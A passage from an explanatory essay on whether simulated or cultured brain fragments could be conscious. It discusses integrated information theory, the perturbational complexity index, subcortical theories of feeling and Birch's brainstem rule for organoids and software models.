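Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, worked this out for very small systems by comparing simple circuits with a basic computer that simulated them perfectly. In one such pair, described in *Only what exists can cause* (2022), a circuit of four logic gates is a single complex, while the 117-gate computer that simulates it has a φ of zero as a whole and breaks up into what the paper calls "dust". Findlay and colleagues showed that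 the computer breaks up this way regardless of what the simulated circuit does. Going from 117 gates to a supercomputer is a big extrapolation, and they say only that a computer could "possibly" simulate a brain's neurons without replicating its experience.

If the theory is right, the Fugaku supercomputer had no more of a mouse's experience while simulating a mouse cortex than it would have had while forecasting the weather. Adding a simulated thalamus or brainstem wouldn't change this. In the earlier formula for a simulated fragment, P(software can feel) would be close to zero for any conventional computer, and it would hardly matter how the modeller divided or joined the fragments.

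Neuromorphic hardware could be different if each neuron has its own physical circuit and the circuits affect one another as the neurons do. Tononi and Koch think that such a device could one day approximate human consciousness. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) similarly concludes that a silicon brain with nearly the same causal structure as ours would be conscious in the same sense as we are. Moving a model of visual cortex from a supercomputer to such a chip could therefore create a subject without changing the model's output. An ethics committee that reviewed only the model, and not the hardware, would miss this. The committee couldn't rely on the label "neuromorphic" either, because in many digital neuromorphic chips one circuit simulates hundreds of neurons in turn, which makes them more like ordinary computers.

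*Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) criticises this verdict using the thought experiment about replacing a person's neurons one by one. If a conventional computer took over the neurons' work, the theory would imply, as Searle held, that the experience vanished.

### Are forty logic gates more conscious than a person?

Mayeux also proved a minimum for the amount of experience, Φ, in the exclusive-or ring when all its units are on:

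Φ ≥ 2^⌊N²/8⌋ × 2^(−N) / (2N) − 1

where the brackets mean rounding down. For 20 units this is more than 26 million, and for 40 units it is about 1.8 × 10⁴⁶. Anyone could build a ring of 40 such gates cheaply, and when all its units are on it just stays in that state for ever. *AI and Consciousness* notes that, on this theory, one could straightforwardly design AI systems with arbitrarily high degrees of consciousness.

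The computer scientist Scott Aaronson made a similar objection in 2014, using grids of simple logic gates. In *Giulio Tononi and Me*, he imagines someone who defines temperature so that boiling water is colder than ice. We would reject the definition, because "heat" means whatever boiling water has more of than ice. By the same reasoning, a measure that ranks a grid of gates above a person isn't measuring consciousness.

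Tononi accepted that a large enough grid would be conscious. He pointed out that parts of the visual cortex are arranged like grids, and that looking at a blank wall is an experience even though little seems to be happening. This reply is consistent, and intuitions about unfamiliar systems can be wrong. But most people have less reason to believe any of the theory's postulates than to believe that they themselves are more conscious than 40 logic gates. At the very least, Φ is a poor guide to how much a system's welfare matters.

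### Subjects that depend on distant changes

The pair in Marshall and colleagues' network became a subject although its φs stayed the same. Conversely, strengthening connections elsewhere in a brain could raise a larger group's φs above that of a smaller group within it. The smaller group would then stop being a subject, even though its neurons kept firing exactly as before. In one of Albantakis and colleagues' six-unit networks, a core of four units is only slightly more integrated than the whole, so a small adjustment might be enough to change which units belong to the subject.

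This is hard to accept for anything like pain, which seems to depend on what is happening in the sufferer, not on whether the sufferer has become part of something larger. Defenders can reply that an experience must have a border somewhere, and that the sudden split between hemispheres is at least a prediction. It would be hard to test, because if the hemisphere that controls speech kept describing its own experience, a listener might not notice when the other became a separate subject.

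### What nobody can calculate or test

A system of n units contains 2ⁿ − 1 groups, and the number of ways to divide each group grows even faster. Mayeux puts the practical limit for exact calculations at roughly a dozen units, while the Blue Brain column has 31,346 neurons and about 10⁹⁴³⁶ groups. Mayeux could prove results about rings of any size because every unit in them follows the same rule, but cortex is much less regular. Researchers therefore rely on indirect measures such as the perturbational complexity index, and any statement about the φs of a real slice is an extrapolation from toy networks.

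Behaviour can't settle the matter either. *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies* (2020) describes two circuits that operate a simple tollbooth identically. One has feedback and a Φ above zero, while the other has no feedback and a Φ of zero. No test of their behaviour could show that the theory's distinction between them is correct. Tononi and Koch answer that researchers should first test the theory on people, who can report their experiences, and then extrapolate. That is reasonable for sleep and anaesthesia, but an isolated slice can't report anything.

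In September 2023, 124 researchers signed an open letter that called integrated information theory pseudoscience. They objected that it probably implies that organoids and very early fetuses are conscious, and they worried about its influence on organoid research, abortion and the treatment of coma patients. Others, including the philosopher David Chalmers, thought the label was far too strong, though Chalmers also sees many problems with the theory.

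Supporters of integrated information theory and global workspace theory helped design a large experiment on 256 people, whose results were published in 2025. Some predictions of each theory succeeded and others failed. The team didn't find the lasting synchrony within the back of the cortex that integrated information theory had predicted. Because its predictions can fail in this way, the theory is not pseudoscience. But the experiment studied what happens in intact brains when people see things, and it didn't test the exclusion postulate, which implies that a cut can create a subject, or the claim that a simulated brain would lack the original's experience. These parts of the theory matter most for fragments and have the least evidence behind them.

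## Measuring complexity in simulated and living fragments

Nobody can calculate the integrated information of a real piece of cortex, but researchers can stimulate one and measure how complicated its response is. In an awake person, a brief pulse to the cortex sets off activity that spreads from region to region and keeps changing. In deep sleep, the same pulse produces either a short local response or a single large wave that looks much the same everywhere. Casali and colleagues (2013) turned this difference into a number, the perturbational complexity index (PCI), in *A Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior*. Tononi, who proposed integrated information theory, was one of them, but PCI can be useful even if the theory is false, because researchers have tested it on people who could say whether they had been conscious.

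### From a pulse to a score

Calculating a person's PCI takes five steps.

1. Researchers send a magnetic pulse through the skull into one patch of cortex and record the response with about 60 electrodes on the scalp. They repeat this well over a hundred times and average the recordings.
2. From the average, they estimate which parts of the cortex were active at each moment in the first 300 milliseconds.
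3. They draw up a grid with a row for each site and a column for each moment. They write 1 where activity was significantly stronger than before the pulse, and 0 everywhere else.
4. They compress the grid with a Lempel–Ziv algorithm, a relative of the one that makes zip files. It counts how many different "words" it needs to spell out the grid.
5. They divide this count by roughly the number of words that a random grid would need if it had the same size and the same share of 1s.

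In symbols,

PCI = C × log₂(L) / (L × H)

where C is the number of words, L the number of entries in the grid and H the "source entropy". If a fraction p of the entries are 1s, then

H = −p log₂(p) − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A toy example with four sites and four moments shows how the compression works. In the first response below, every site switches on for two moments and then off, as in a slow wave. In the second, activity starts at site A and moves around.

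| Site | Wave-like response | Varied response |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 1 0 0 | 1 1 0 0 |
| B | 1 1 0 0 | 0 1 1 1 |
| C | 1 1 0 0 | 0 0 1 0 |
| D | 1 1 0 0 | 0 1 0 1 |

Reading down the columns, one moment at a time, gives the strings 1111111100000000 and 1000110101100101. The algorithm then cuts each string into words. A word ends as soon as it forms a sequence that has not already appeared in the string (overlaps count as appearances), and the last word is whatever remains:

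1 | 11111110 | 0000000

1 | 0 | 001 | 101 | 01100 | 101

The wave needs three words and the varied response needs six. Half the entries in each grid are 1s, so H is 1, and with L = 16 the formula reduces to C/4. This gives scores of 0.75 for the wave and 1.5 for the varied response. The varied response rightly scores twice as high, but both numbers are far too big, since real scores normally stay below 1. The correction for size works properly only for large grids.

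### How well PCI works in people

Casali and colleagues tested 32 healthy people. Scores ranged from 0.44 to 0.67 when people were awake, and from 0.12 to 0.31 when they were in deep sleep or under the anaesthetics midazolam, xenon or propofol. A stronger pulse made little difference. One person scored 0.51 when awake, 0.21 when asleep with a weak pulse, and 0.23 when asleep with a strong pulse, even though the strong pulse set off a wave across much of the cortex. Two patients with locked-in syndrome, who could communicate only by moving their eyes up and down, scored as high as healthy people.

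Casarotto and colleagues (2016), in *Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity*, used a larger group of 150 people, all of whom could report whether they had been conscious. A cut-off of 0.31 separated the conscious from the unconscious states without error, but the team had chosen the cut-off to fit these people, which makes the result slightly less impressive. In a harder test, on patients with brain injuries, the same cut-off detected 94.7% of those in a minimally conscious state. *Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients* found high scores in 11 of 12 minimally conscious patients in an independent sample.

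The results for patients who showed only reflexes are more puzzling. Nine of the 43 in Casarotto's sample scored above the cut-off, as did four of 11 in the replication. Those who did may have been conscious but unable to show it, or their PCI scores may have been false positives.

### Slices and cultures

Researchers can calculate PCI for a slice of cortex by stimulating it with a small electric current and recording from electrodes in the tissue. D'Andola and colleagues did this in 2018 with slices that were producing slow waves. When they added noradrenaline and carbachol, a drug that mimics acetylcholine, less synchronised activity replaced the waves and PCI rose.

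Barbero-Castillo, Mateos-Aparicio and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of GABAA and GABAB Inhibition on Cortical Dynamics and Perturbational Complexity*, got a similar result with slices of ferret visual cortex 0.4 millimetres thick. The slices scored 0.10 on average during slow waves and 0.14 after the team added both drugs, cooled the tissue slightly and lowered its calcium. The team then gradually blocked fast inhibition, which made the neurons fire together in something close to an epileptic discharge, and the score fell again. This fits Sandberg's view that seizure-like activity would count against an emulation being conscious.

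Drugs raise PCI much less in flat cultures than in slices. A slice keeps the wiring it had in the animal, whereas neurons in a flat culture like DishBrain connect roughly at random. In *Spontaneous and Perturbational Complexity in Cortical Cultures* (2021), Colombi, Nieus and colleagues gave carbachol to nine cultures of neurons from rat embryos. The neurons stopped bursting in unison, and a measure of the complexity of their spontaneous activity rose by about 130%. PCI rose by only 22%, and excluding one unusual culture reduced the rise to a statistically insignificant 11%. The researchers compare this with rises of about 80% in slices treated with activating drugs and about 100% in people from deep sleep to waking.

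The team concludes that activating drugs may not be enough if a network lacks the right architecture. A modeller who added an acetylcholine setting to a randomly wired network might therefore get activity that resembled wakefulness without a wake-like response to a pulse. But the evidence for this is weak, because the sample was only nine cultures, the team identified the unusual one only after seeing the results, and the cultures received carbachol alone while the ferret slices also received noradrenaline.

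### A high score from 68 averages

In *A comprehensive neural simulation of slow-wave sleep and highly responsive wakefulness dynamics*, Goldman, Kusch and colleagues (2023) calculated PCI for TVB-AdEx, a model of the human cortex. The model divides the cortex into 68 regions and tracks the average firing rates of excitatory and inhibitory cells in each, rather than simulating individual neurons. It also includes a variable for adaptation, the tendency of neurons to become less excitable after they fire. The strengths of the connections between regions come from brain scans. Because acetylcholine suppresses adaptation in a living brain, the model uses low adaptation to represent waking and high adaptation to represent deep sleep.

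Goldman and colleagues stimulated one region 40 times at each of four levels of adaptation. PCI was high at 0, 20 and 40 picoamps and dropped sharply at 60, when the model began to produce slow waves.

Sacha, Tesler and colleagues (2025), in *A computational approach to evaluate how molecular mechanisms impact large-scale brain activity*, used a similar model to simulate anaesthesia. They imitated propofol by making inhibitory signals last 7 milliseconds instead of 5. To imitate drugs that block NMDA receptors, such as xenon and ketamine, they shortened excitatory signals from 5 milliseconds to 3.75. They also raised adaptation in both cases. Both simulated drugs lowered PCI. PCI also falls in people under propofol and xenon, but it stays high under ketamine. The model therefore failed for people who are unresponsive but having experiences, which is where a measure of consciousness is most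 useful.

Much smaller models can also reproduce the change. Barbero-Castillo and colleagues built a network of 2,500 cells that scored 0.08 in its slow-wave state and 0.14 when they blocked the potassium leak. Their living slices had nearly the same scores.

Nobody thinks that 68 sets of averages on an ordinary workstation are conscious in one setting and unconscious in another. So a wake-like score can't be sufficient evidence of consciousness, at least in a simulation.

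A hypothetical box with 60 lamps and a memory chip leads to the same conclusion without relying on intuitions about models. Whenever someone taps the box, the lamps flash the same stored sequence, which a random number generator produced in advance. The response repeats exactly, so it would pass the statistical test in step 3, and it hardly compresses because the sequence is random. If the sequence were long enough, the box would have a PCI of about 1, higher than any awake person in Casali's study, even though no lamp affects another. In a brain, the pulse reaches one patch of cortex and the rest of the response has to travel through the brain's own connections, so a complex response is a sign of interaction. The PCI formula does not test whether the response arose this way.

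PCI works in people because we already know that a human brain can support consciousness, so the score only has to help show whether a particular brain is currently in a suitable state. With a simulated cortex, the main doubt is whether the system can support consciousness at all, and PCI provides little evidence about that.

A wake-like score is some evidence that a model is accurate. It means that a disturbance spreads through the model somewhat as it would through a waking brain, which is a harder test than matching spontaneous activity. It also strengthens the case for applying Sandberg's principle of analogy to the model.

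### Why the human cut-off doesn't carry over

It is tempting to apply the cut-off of 0.31 to fragments anyway. The table shows what would happen.

| System | Recording | Sleep-like or untreated | Awake or activated | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Scalp, about 60 channels | 0.12–0.31 | 0.44–0.67 | Casali and colleagues |
| Ferret slices | 16 electrodes in the tissue | 0.10 | 0.14 | Barbero-Castillo and colleagues |
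| Model of 2,500 cells | 20 virtual electrodes | 0.08 | 0.14 | Barbero-Castillo and colleagues |
| One rat culture of the nine | 60 channels under the cells | 0.22 | 0.35 | Colombi and colleagues |

Colombi and colleagues warn against judging slices and layers of cells by the human standard. By that standard, an activated slice would be as unconscious as someone under deep anaesthesia, while a layer of randomly connected cells given carbachol would be conscious.

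The scores differ partly because the recordings differ. A scalp electrode picks up the combined activity of a large area of cortex, so a high score in a person means that distant regions are responding in different ways. The electrodes in a culture are 0.2 millimetres apart and pick up the spikes of nearby cells. A culture and a brain could therefore have the same score for different reasons. The grids also differ in size, and small grids can inflate the score, as the toy example showed.

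The score also depends on the procedure. With 15 pulses, the ferret slices scored 0.092, and with 30 or more they scored about 0.084. In *General Anesthesia Disrupts Complex Cortical Dynamics in Response to Intracranial Electrical Stimulation*, Arena, Comolatti and colleagues (2021) implanted electrodes in rats and found that propofol and the anaesthetic gas sevoflurane made the brain's responses much simpler, as in people. But the results in rats depended on where and how strongly they stimulated, while in awake people the location and strength of the pulse make no significant difference. If results depend on these choices even in another mammal's whole brain, a fixed threshold for slices is not realistic.

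Simulations complicate this further because modellers often redefine the score. Breyton, Fousek and colleagues (2025), in *Spatiotemporal brain complexity quantifies consciousness outside of perturbation paradigms*, divided the complexity of their model's activity after a pulse by its complexity without one, so a score of 1 means the pulse did not change the complexity. Their highest scores were around 5. Stikvoort, Pérez-Ordoyo and colleagues (2025), in *Nonequilibrium brain dynamics elicited as the origin of perturbative complexity*, fitted models of 90 brain regions to individual people's brain scans and got average scores between 116 and 173.

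Stikvoort's results also show that scores can be hard to compare within one study. The team used two sets of scans. In the first, the models of awake people averaged 173 and those of deep sleepers 131. In the second, the models of healthy awake people averaged 130 and those of patients who showed only reflexes 116. The scores are in the expected order within each set, but the average for awake people in the second is almost the same as the average for deep sleepers in the first.

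Collecting more scores from slices will not produce a threshold for them, because researchers cannot confirm from a slice what its score means. Cecconi and colleagues illustrated this problem with their thermometer.

### Measures that need no pulse

Magnetic stimulation requires an elaborate clinical set-up, so several teams have looked for signs of complexity in spontaneous activity instead.

Breyton and colleagues compared 15 people's brain waves while they were awake and under propofol, xenon or ketamine. One of their measures, "fluidity", tracks how much the pattern of correlations between regions changes from moment to moment. It perfectly separated waking from anaesthesia in all ten people given propofol or xenon. Applying Lempel–Ziv compression directly to the spontaneous activity worked less well, as waking and anaesthesia values overlapped in two of the five people given xenon.

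*Thermodynamics of consciousness* (Berjaga-Buisan, Monti and colleagues, 2026) uses an idea from physics to measure how far a brain is from equilibrium. If a system is in equilibrium, like a glass of water at room temperature, its spontaneous fluctuations contain enough information to predict how it will respond to a small push. In a living brain this prediction fails, and the failure is larger the further the brain is from equilibrium. The team calculated the size of the failure from a model fitted to each person's spontaneous brain waves, without stimulating the brain. It was larger in people who were awake or under ketamine than in those under propofol or xenon, with no overlap, and it correlated strongly with PCI (0.84, where 1 is a perfect correlation). The 15 participants, five for each drug, were probably the same 15 as in Breyton's study, so this is not fully independent support for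 Breyton's findings.

Other measures serve as rough substitutes for integrated information. The one that rose by 130% in Colombi's cultures is called neural complexity:

NC = Σₙ ⟨ MI(group of n sites ; all the other sites) ⟩

MI is mutual information, the number of bits of information that one group's activity provides about the activity of the rest. The angle brackets stand for an average over many random choices of the group, and the sum runs over group sizes. One can calculate this in seconds for a network far too large for an exact φs. But two unconnected groups of neurons can share information because both receive the same input. Stikvoort and colleagues measured the asymmetry of connections by counting the pairs of regions in which one influences the other much more than the reverse. The count was higher in models of awake people than in models of people in deep sleep. In an emulation,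 a modeller could read this asymmetry directly from the wiring.

Measures of spontaneous activity can mislead in both directions. In the cultures, neural complexity rose steeply while the response to a pulse barely changed, and Colombi and colleagues suspect that the neurons had simply become noisier. *Dissociations between spontaneous EEG features and the Perturbational Complexity Index* describes the opposite problem in some minimally conscious patients. Their resting brain waves suggested unconsciousness, but they all had a high PCI and showed signs of awareness.

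Modellers have little reason to accept this loss of accuracy. They can stimulate any neuron in a simulation directly, as often as they like and with almost no effort, and can return the model to exactly the same state before each pulse. Measures that need no pulse are useful for fragments of living tissue and for existing recordings, but measures that use a pulse are better for simulations.

### Comparing a model with itself

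Most of these difficulties disappear when a modeller compares one model before and after a change. Suppose a team plans to attach an arousal system to a simulated patch of cortex. The team can measure PCI before and after attaching it, using the same pulse, sites, time window and number of trials. It should leave the arousal system's neurons out of the grid, because adding rows would change the score even if the cortex behaved as before.

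In the network of 2,500 cells, each of the two scores had a margin of about 0.01, far less than the gap between them, which suggests that the team would easily notice a similar shift in its patch. The team wouldn't know whether the patch had become conscious, but it would know that the patch's responses had changed from sleep-like to wake-like. That would be a sensible point to pause and review the project.

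The change may be abrupt. In Goldman's model, PCI collapsed between one level of adaptation and the next. A team attaching an arousal system would go the other way, from a sleep-like to a wake-like state, and could miss the transition if it connected everything at full strength. Strengthening the connections gradually and measuring at each step would show where the transition lies.

A steady PCI score would not prove that nothing important had happened. When Barbero-Castillo and colleagues cooled their drugged slices and lowered the calcium, the activity became visibly less synchronised, but PCI did not rise further. The score could also stay level while the team added the circuits that make pain unpleasant, because PCI measures how varied a response is and those circuits might not add variety. A laboratory that uses PCI as an alarm therefore also needs a list of parts whose addition triggers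 a review regardless of the score.

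## Brainstem arousal and the origin of feeling

In the 1930s the physiologist Frédéric Bremer cut through cats' brainstems at two levels. After a cut at the bottom, where the brainstem meets the spinal cord, the cortex still alternated between sleeping and waking rhythms. But after a cut at the top, through the midbrain, it produced slow waves like those of sleep. Something in the brainstem between the two cuts was therefore keeping the cortex awake. Most neuroscientists think this region activates the cortex, and the cortex produces feeling. A minority think feeling itself begins in the upper brainstem. If they are right, a modeller who adds a brainstem to a simulated cortex may be adding the part that can suffer.

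### How the brainstem wakes the cortex

*A Century Searching for the Neurons Necessary for Wakefulness* (Grady, Boes and Geerling, 2022) describes how later researchers narrowed the search. In cats, moving the cut by a few millimetres determined whether the brain showed waking rhythms or coma. In people, the injuries that cause coma overlap in a small area of the upper pons, just below the midbrain. This area is the only place in the nervous system where a single small injury can cause coma.

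The reticular formation, a net of scattered cells, runs through this area from the bottom of the brainstem to the hypothalamus. In 1949 Giuseppe Moruzzi and Horace Magoun stimulated it electrically in cats, and the cortex switched to waking rhythms. *Trigeminal, Visceral and Vestibular Inputs May Improve Cognitive Functions* describes how cortical neurons then fire continuously instead of repeatedly falling silent together, as they do in deep sleep, and only those that are close together or working on the same task synchronise.

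The signals reach the cortex by two main routes, one through the thalamus and the other through the hypothalamus and the basal forebrain (a group of nuclei under the front of the brain). The table summarises Grady and colleagues' account of what happened when researchers activated or disabled individual parts of the system, mostly in rats and mice.

| Part | Main chemical | When activated | When disabled |
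|---|---|---|---|
| Parabrachial nucleus | Glutamate | Hours of continuous waking | Coma in one rat experiment, but not in many others |
| Locus coeruleus | Noradrenaline | Immediate waking from sleep | Slightly less waking |
| Dorsal raphe | Serotonin | Conflicting results | Little consistent change |
| Cholinergic nuclei of the brainstem | Acetylcholine | Little extra waking | Little or moderate loss of waking |
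| Ventral tegmental area | Dopamine | Waking | About 30% less waking |
| Lateral hypothalamus | Orexin | Longer waking | Narcolepsy, but a normal total amount of waking |
| Posterior hypothalamus | Histamine | Longer waking after stress | Little change |
| Basal forebrain | GABA | Much more waking | About 30% less waking |

None of these chemicals seems to be necessary for waking. Mice with almost no serotonin slept less than normal mice, for example, but only because they couldn't keep warm. They slept normally in cages at 33°C.

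A small injury can cause coma, yet disabling any one of the known cell groups has little effect. Grady and colleagues consider two explanations. Many groups may jointly maintain waking, or the essential neurons may be a group that nobody has yet identified. They find the first explanation hard to reconcile with evidence that one cut abolishes waking while another nearby does not. If the essential group is unidentified, a modeller could simulate every nucleus in the table and still omit it.

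### From being awake to feeling something

A person can be awake without feeling much, so the subcortical theory of feeling needs more than an arousal system. Its supporters point to several neighbouring structures. The periaqueductal grey is a cylinder of tissue around the fluid-filled channel through the midbrain. It receives pain signals from the spinal cord and can send signals back to reduce them. Stimulating one part of it makes an animal flee or cry out, while stimulating another makes it freeze. The parabrachial nucleus receives signals about pain, taste and the internal organs. The hypothalamus monitors needs such as food, water and warmth. The superior colliculus lies above the periaqueductal grey, in the roof of the midbrain. It combines sight, sound and touch into maps of where things are, and turns the eyes and head towards them.

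*Consciousness without a cerebral cortex* (Merker, 2007) proposes a reason why these structures would together produce experience. The best thing for an animal to do next depends on what it needs, what is around it and what position its body is in. A thirsty animal might do best to go to the nearer of two pools, unless it is already running towards the other. Merker thinks that the midbrain brings all three kinds of information into one simulated space, with a body at the centre of a world, and that this simulation is the basic form of consciousness.

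Breathing, for example, is normally automatic and unnoticed. When the gases in the blood reach dangerous levels, the animal may have to act on its surroundings, perhaps by clearing its airway or leaving a pit full of carbon dioxide. Breathing enters consciousness only then, as a panicky feeling of suffocation that requires no sophisticated thought.

Other supporters emphasise different parts of the system. Jaak Panksepp studied emotional circuits that mammals share below the cortex. Antonio Damasio starts from feelings such as hunger, pain and cold, which track the state of the body, but also gives some parts of the cortex an important role. Mark Solms puts the arousal system and the periaqueductal grey at the centre. In *When does consciousness arise?*, Sal-Sarria, Solms and Turnbull (2026) call these two the minimal architecture for sentience, in which the arousal system keeps the brain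 awake and the periaqueductal grey makes being awake feel good or bad. They suggest a primitive form of feeling may therefore begin in the third trimester of pregnancy, well before the cortex matures.

### Animals and children with little or no cortex

Much of the evidence for this theory fits the opposing view equally well. Coma after a brainstem injury shows that the cortex needs the brainstem, but the brainstem may only keep the cortex running. Birch, explaining the opposing view, notes that a computer also stops when someone pulls out its power cable. Electrical stimulation of the periaqueductal grey provokes powerful emotions in people, but their cortex could have produced those feelings.

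The neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield and his colleague Herbert Jasper drew on 750 epilepsy operations in which they removed large pieces of cortex while patients were awake and talking. The removals never interrupted consciousness. As with the removal of a single column, this does not rule out that experience depends on the cortex as a whole. *Cortical lesions causing loss of consciousness are anticorrelated with the dorsal brainstem* reports findings consistent with that possibility. Among 171 patients with cortical damage, no single site explained loss of consciousness, but it was more likely after damage to regions whose activity normally falls as that of the upper brainstem rises.

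Brains with a brainstem and little or no cortex could distinguish the two views. Rats still groom, swim, play, defend themselves and mate after surgeons remove their cortex. Females can raise pups, though less well than normal females. *What might decorticate rats tell us about the distribution of consciousness?* lists what the rats lose, including fine control of the tongue, food hoarding and the ability to reason abstractly about places. The rats still quickly learn to avoid a source of electric shocks, although unlike normal rats they don't bury it in sawdust.

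That essay sets out four ways to read these results. Experience may come from the midbrain in all mammals, or from the midbrain in rats but the cortex in humans. Humans may have both kinds. Or rats may not be conscious at all, with or without a cortex. The last reading is logically possible, but it defends the view that experience comes from the cortex only by denying that nearly every laboratory mammal has feelings.

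The human cases are children with hydranencephaly, in whom fluid replaces most of the cerebral hemispheres, usually before birth. Alan Shewmon and colleagues examined four of these children and judged all of them conscious by ordinary neurological criteria. In a passage quoted in *The Hard Problem of Consciousness and the Free Energy Principle*, Merker reports reading more than 26,000 emails between parents and carers and spending a week with five families on a trip to Disney World. The children Merker met were awake and responded to their surroundings. Some children with the condition learned to start a toy by throwing a switch, according to Science News' *Consciousness in the Raw*.

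This evidence has limits. The sample is only four children, and parents know their own child well but are not neutral observers. *An evidence-based critical review of the mind-brain identity theory* also points out that the children kept some cortex, and that one child's brain scan shows a remnant of the frontal lobe.

### The view that the brainstem only enables feeling

*Neural Design Principles for Subjective Experience* says the current consensus is that human experience requires the cortex, and it calls past arguments for subcortical feeling overreaching. *Towards a comparative science of emotion* takes a milder position, treating Merker's theory as a distinctly minority view that the evidence doesn't exclude.

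Adults who lose most of the cortex on both sides usually enter a vegetative state, even though they still have periods of wakefulness. This is probably the best evidence against the subcortical theory. Merker answers that such damage also disrupts the brainstem, which normally receives a lot of input from the cortex. He could be right, and this might explain why children who never had most of their cortex do better than adults who lose it. But it would also mean that a brainstem copied from a normal adult might not work properly without the cortex it developed with.

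Blindsight is also a problem for Merker's view, because people with blindsight report seeing nothing even though their superior colliculus still works. At least in adults, the colliculus doesn't seem to produce visual experience that they can report. Merker could reply that the colliculus supports experience only as part of the larger system, or that the experience it produces never reaches the parts of the brain that control speech.

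*Consciousness is more than wakefulness* (2007) objects that nothing these children or rats do requires reflective consciousness. This is probably true, but it matters less for welfare, because a creature doesn't have to reflect on its pain for the pain to be bad.

The behaviour of the rats and children is good evidence that a brain can want, avoid and learn things with very little cortex. It is weaker evidence that they feel anything, because the dispute is partly about whether such behaviour is a sign of feeling. The subcortical theory probably doesn't explain everything adults experience, but it could be right about basic feelings such as pain and suffocation, which matter most for welfare.

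### Which part would be dangerous to simulate first

The two views disagree about the order in which modellers should worry. The table assumes that software can feel.

| Simulated system | If feeling begins in the upper brainstem | If the brainstem only enables the cortex |
|---|---|---|
| Whole cortex with steady "awake" input | Very low risk | Some risk |
| Arousal nuclei alone | Low risk | Very low risk |
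| Arousal nuclei, periaqueductal grey, colliculus and hypothalamus | High risk, even if the model is small | Very low risk |
| Whole cortex with arousal nuclei | Low risk | High risk |
| All of these together | High risk | High risk |

Merker argues that consciousness depends on whether particular structures connect in a particular way, and explicitly denies that it appears once a brain is large enough. On this theory, a small simulated midbrain could be riskier than the Fugaku mouse cortex.

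Even someone who doubts the subcortical theory might reach that conclusion. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the theory has a 10% chance of being right, and that a good simulated midbrain would then have a 50% chance of being conscious. Its overall chance is 5%. Suppose also that a simulated cortex with steady input has a 10% chance of being conscious if the cortical view is right, or 9% overall. The cortex looks riskier so far. But the midbrain consists largely of circuits for good and bad feelings, so its experiences might have valence with a probability of 90%, against 20% for the cortex:

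midbrain: 0.05 × 0.9 = 4.5%

cortex: 0.09 × 0.2 = 1.8%

With these numbers the midbrain remains the riskier system unless the chance that the subcortical theory is right falls below about 4%.

One version of the theory would lower the risk from ordinary simulations. Sal-Sarria and colleagues cite work by Singer and Damasio showing that signals about the state of the body move slowly along thin fibres with little or no insulation, through chemicals that spread between cells, and through the electric fields of neighbouring neurons. If feeling depends on these processes, a simulated brainstem made of point neurons that exchange only spikes would lack them.

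### Birch's brainstem rule

Birch and Browning (2020), in *Neural Organoids and the Precautionary Principle*, proposed regulating research on an organoid if it contains any structure that would be sufficient for consciousness on a serious theory. Their examples were a discernible midbrain, a thalamus and a cortical subplate (a temporary layer beneath the fetal cortex). They included the midbrain because of Merker's theory, although they considered the evidence for that theory fairly weak. If the same test applied to software, it would already cover models of touch cortex with a simulated thalamus attached.

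In a later paper on organoids, Birch proposes a narrower test, the "brainstem rule". Under this rule, an organoid becomes a "sentience candidate" if it has a working brainstem, including the midbrain, or an artificial equivalent, that regulates arousal and produces sleep-wake cycles. A system is a sentience candidate if its sentience is a realistic enough possibility that ignoring it would be irresponsible, and if there is enough evidence to identify risks and design precautions. Birch doesn't claim that every such organoid would be sentient, or that every organoid without a brainstem is safe.

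Birch hopes that people with very different theories can agree on the rule, because they already agree that a human whose brainstem has permanently stopped working isn't sentient. But they agree only that sentience requires a working brainstem. Someone who thinks feeling arises in the cortex can accept that and still see no risk of sentience in an organoid that has a brainstem and hardly any cortex. To accept the rule, they also have to admit that they might be wrong about the cortex, which is reasonable to ask given how little anyone knows.

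### Does a constant set to "awake" count as arousal?

Many cortical models represent the whole arousal system by one or two fixed numbers. One way to do this is to set the gain of every neuron, which determines how sharply its firing rate rises with its input:

rate = 1 / (1 + e^(−g(x − θ)))

Here x is the input, θ the threshold, g the gain, and 1 the maximum rate. With a gain of 1, an input 0.5 above the threshold produces a rate of 0.62, and an input 0.5 below it produces 0.38. With a gain of 4, the rates are 0.88 and 0.12, so the neuron distinguishes much more clearly between strong and weak inputs.

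A constant gain doesn't satisfy the brainstem rule, because it doesn't regulate anything or produce a cycle. But the rule leaves open whether a system that fails it is sentient for other reasons. As with a disconnected hemisphere, a constant gain might be enough if the brainstem only keeps the rest of the brain active, but not if the brainstem itself produces feeling.

*From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) helps explain the disagreement by sorting theories by the level of description they consider relevant to consciousness. A number that changes the cortex's computation in the right way may replace a brainstem nucleus if only that computation matters, but it is a poor substitute if consciousness depends on how an organism regulates itself, because the number doesn't respond to any need.

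A constant is a crude substitute for brainstem arousal, even if arousal only keeps the cortex active. In *The ascending arousal system shapes neural dynamics to mediate awareness* (2021), Munn, Müller and colleagues used brain scans to study brief bursts of activity in the locus coeruleus and basal forebrain. The bursts coincided with changes in activity across the cortex, and in experienced meditators they accompanied shifts in awareness. A fixed gain might keep a simulated cortex in a waking state, but it can't produce a burst when something important happens.

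### Existing models of arousal and pain

Models that do produce sleep and waking can be remarkably simple. *Sleep Modelling across Physiological Levels* describes networks in which each population stands for a brain area such as the locus coeruleus, the dorsal raphe or part of the hypothalamus. The simplest kind has just two populations, one that promotes waking and one that promotes sleep, and each inhibits the other. A toy version needs two rules:

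1. The sleep neurons fire if D − 0.6W is more than 0.1, where D is the need for sleep and W is 1 when the wake neurons are firing and 0 when they are not.
2. The wake neurons fire whenever the sleep neurons are silent.

The model stays awake until D rises to 0.7. W is 0 during sleep, so the model then stays asleep until D drops to 0.1. If D rises by 0.0375 an hour during waking and falls by 0.075 an hour during sleep, the model is awake for 16 hours and asleep for 8.

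These two rules raise no welfare concern on their own. In an organoid, a sleep-wake cycle suggests that a whole brainstem may have developed, including the midbrain structures that Merker and Solms consider important. The cycle isn't evidence of this in software, because a modeller can write it without the rest of the brainstem. A committee reviewing simulations should therefore ask which structures a model contains and treat the cycle as a secondary sign. However, if feeling arises in the cortex, connecting these two rules to a detailed simulated cortex could matter a great deal, because even rules this simple could switch it on.

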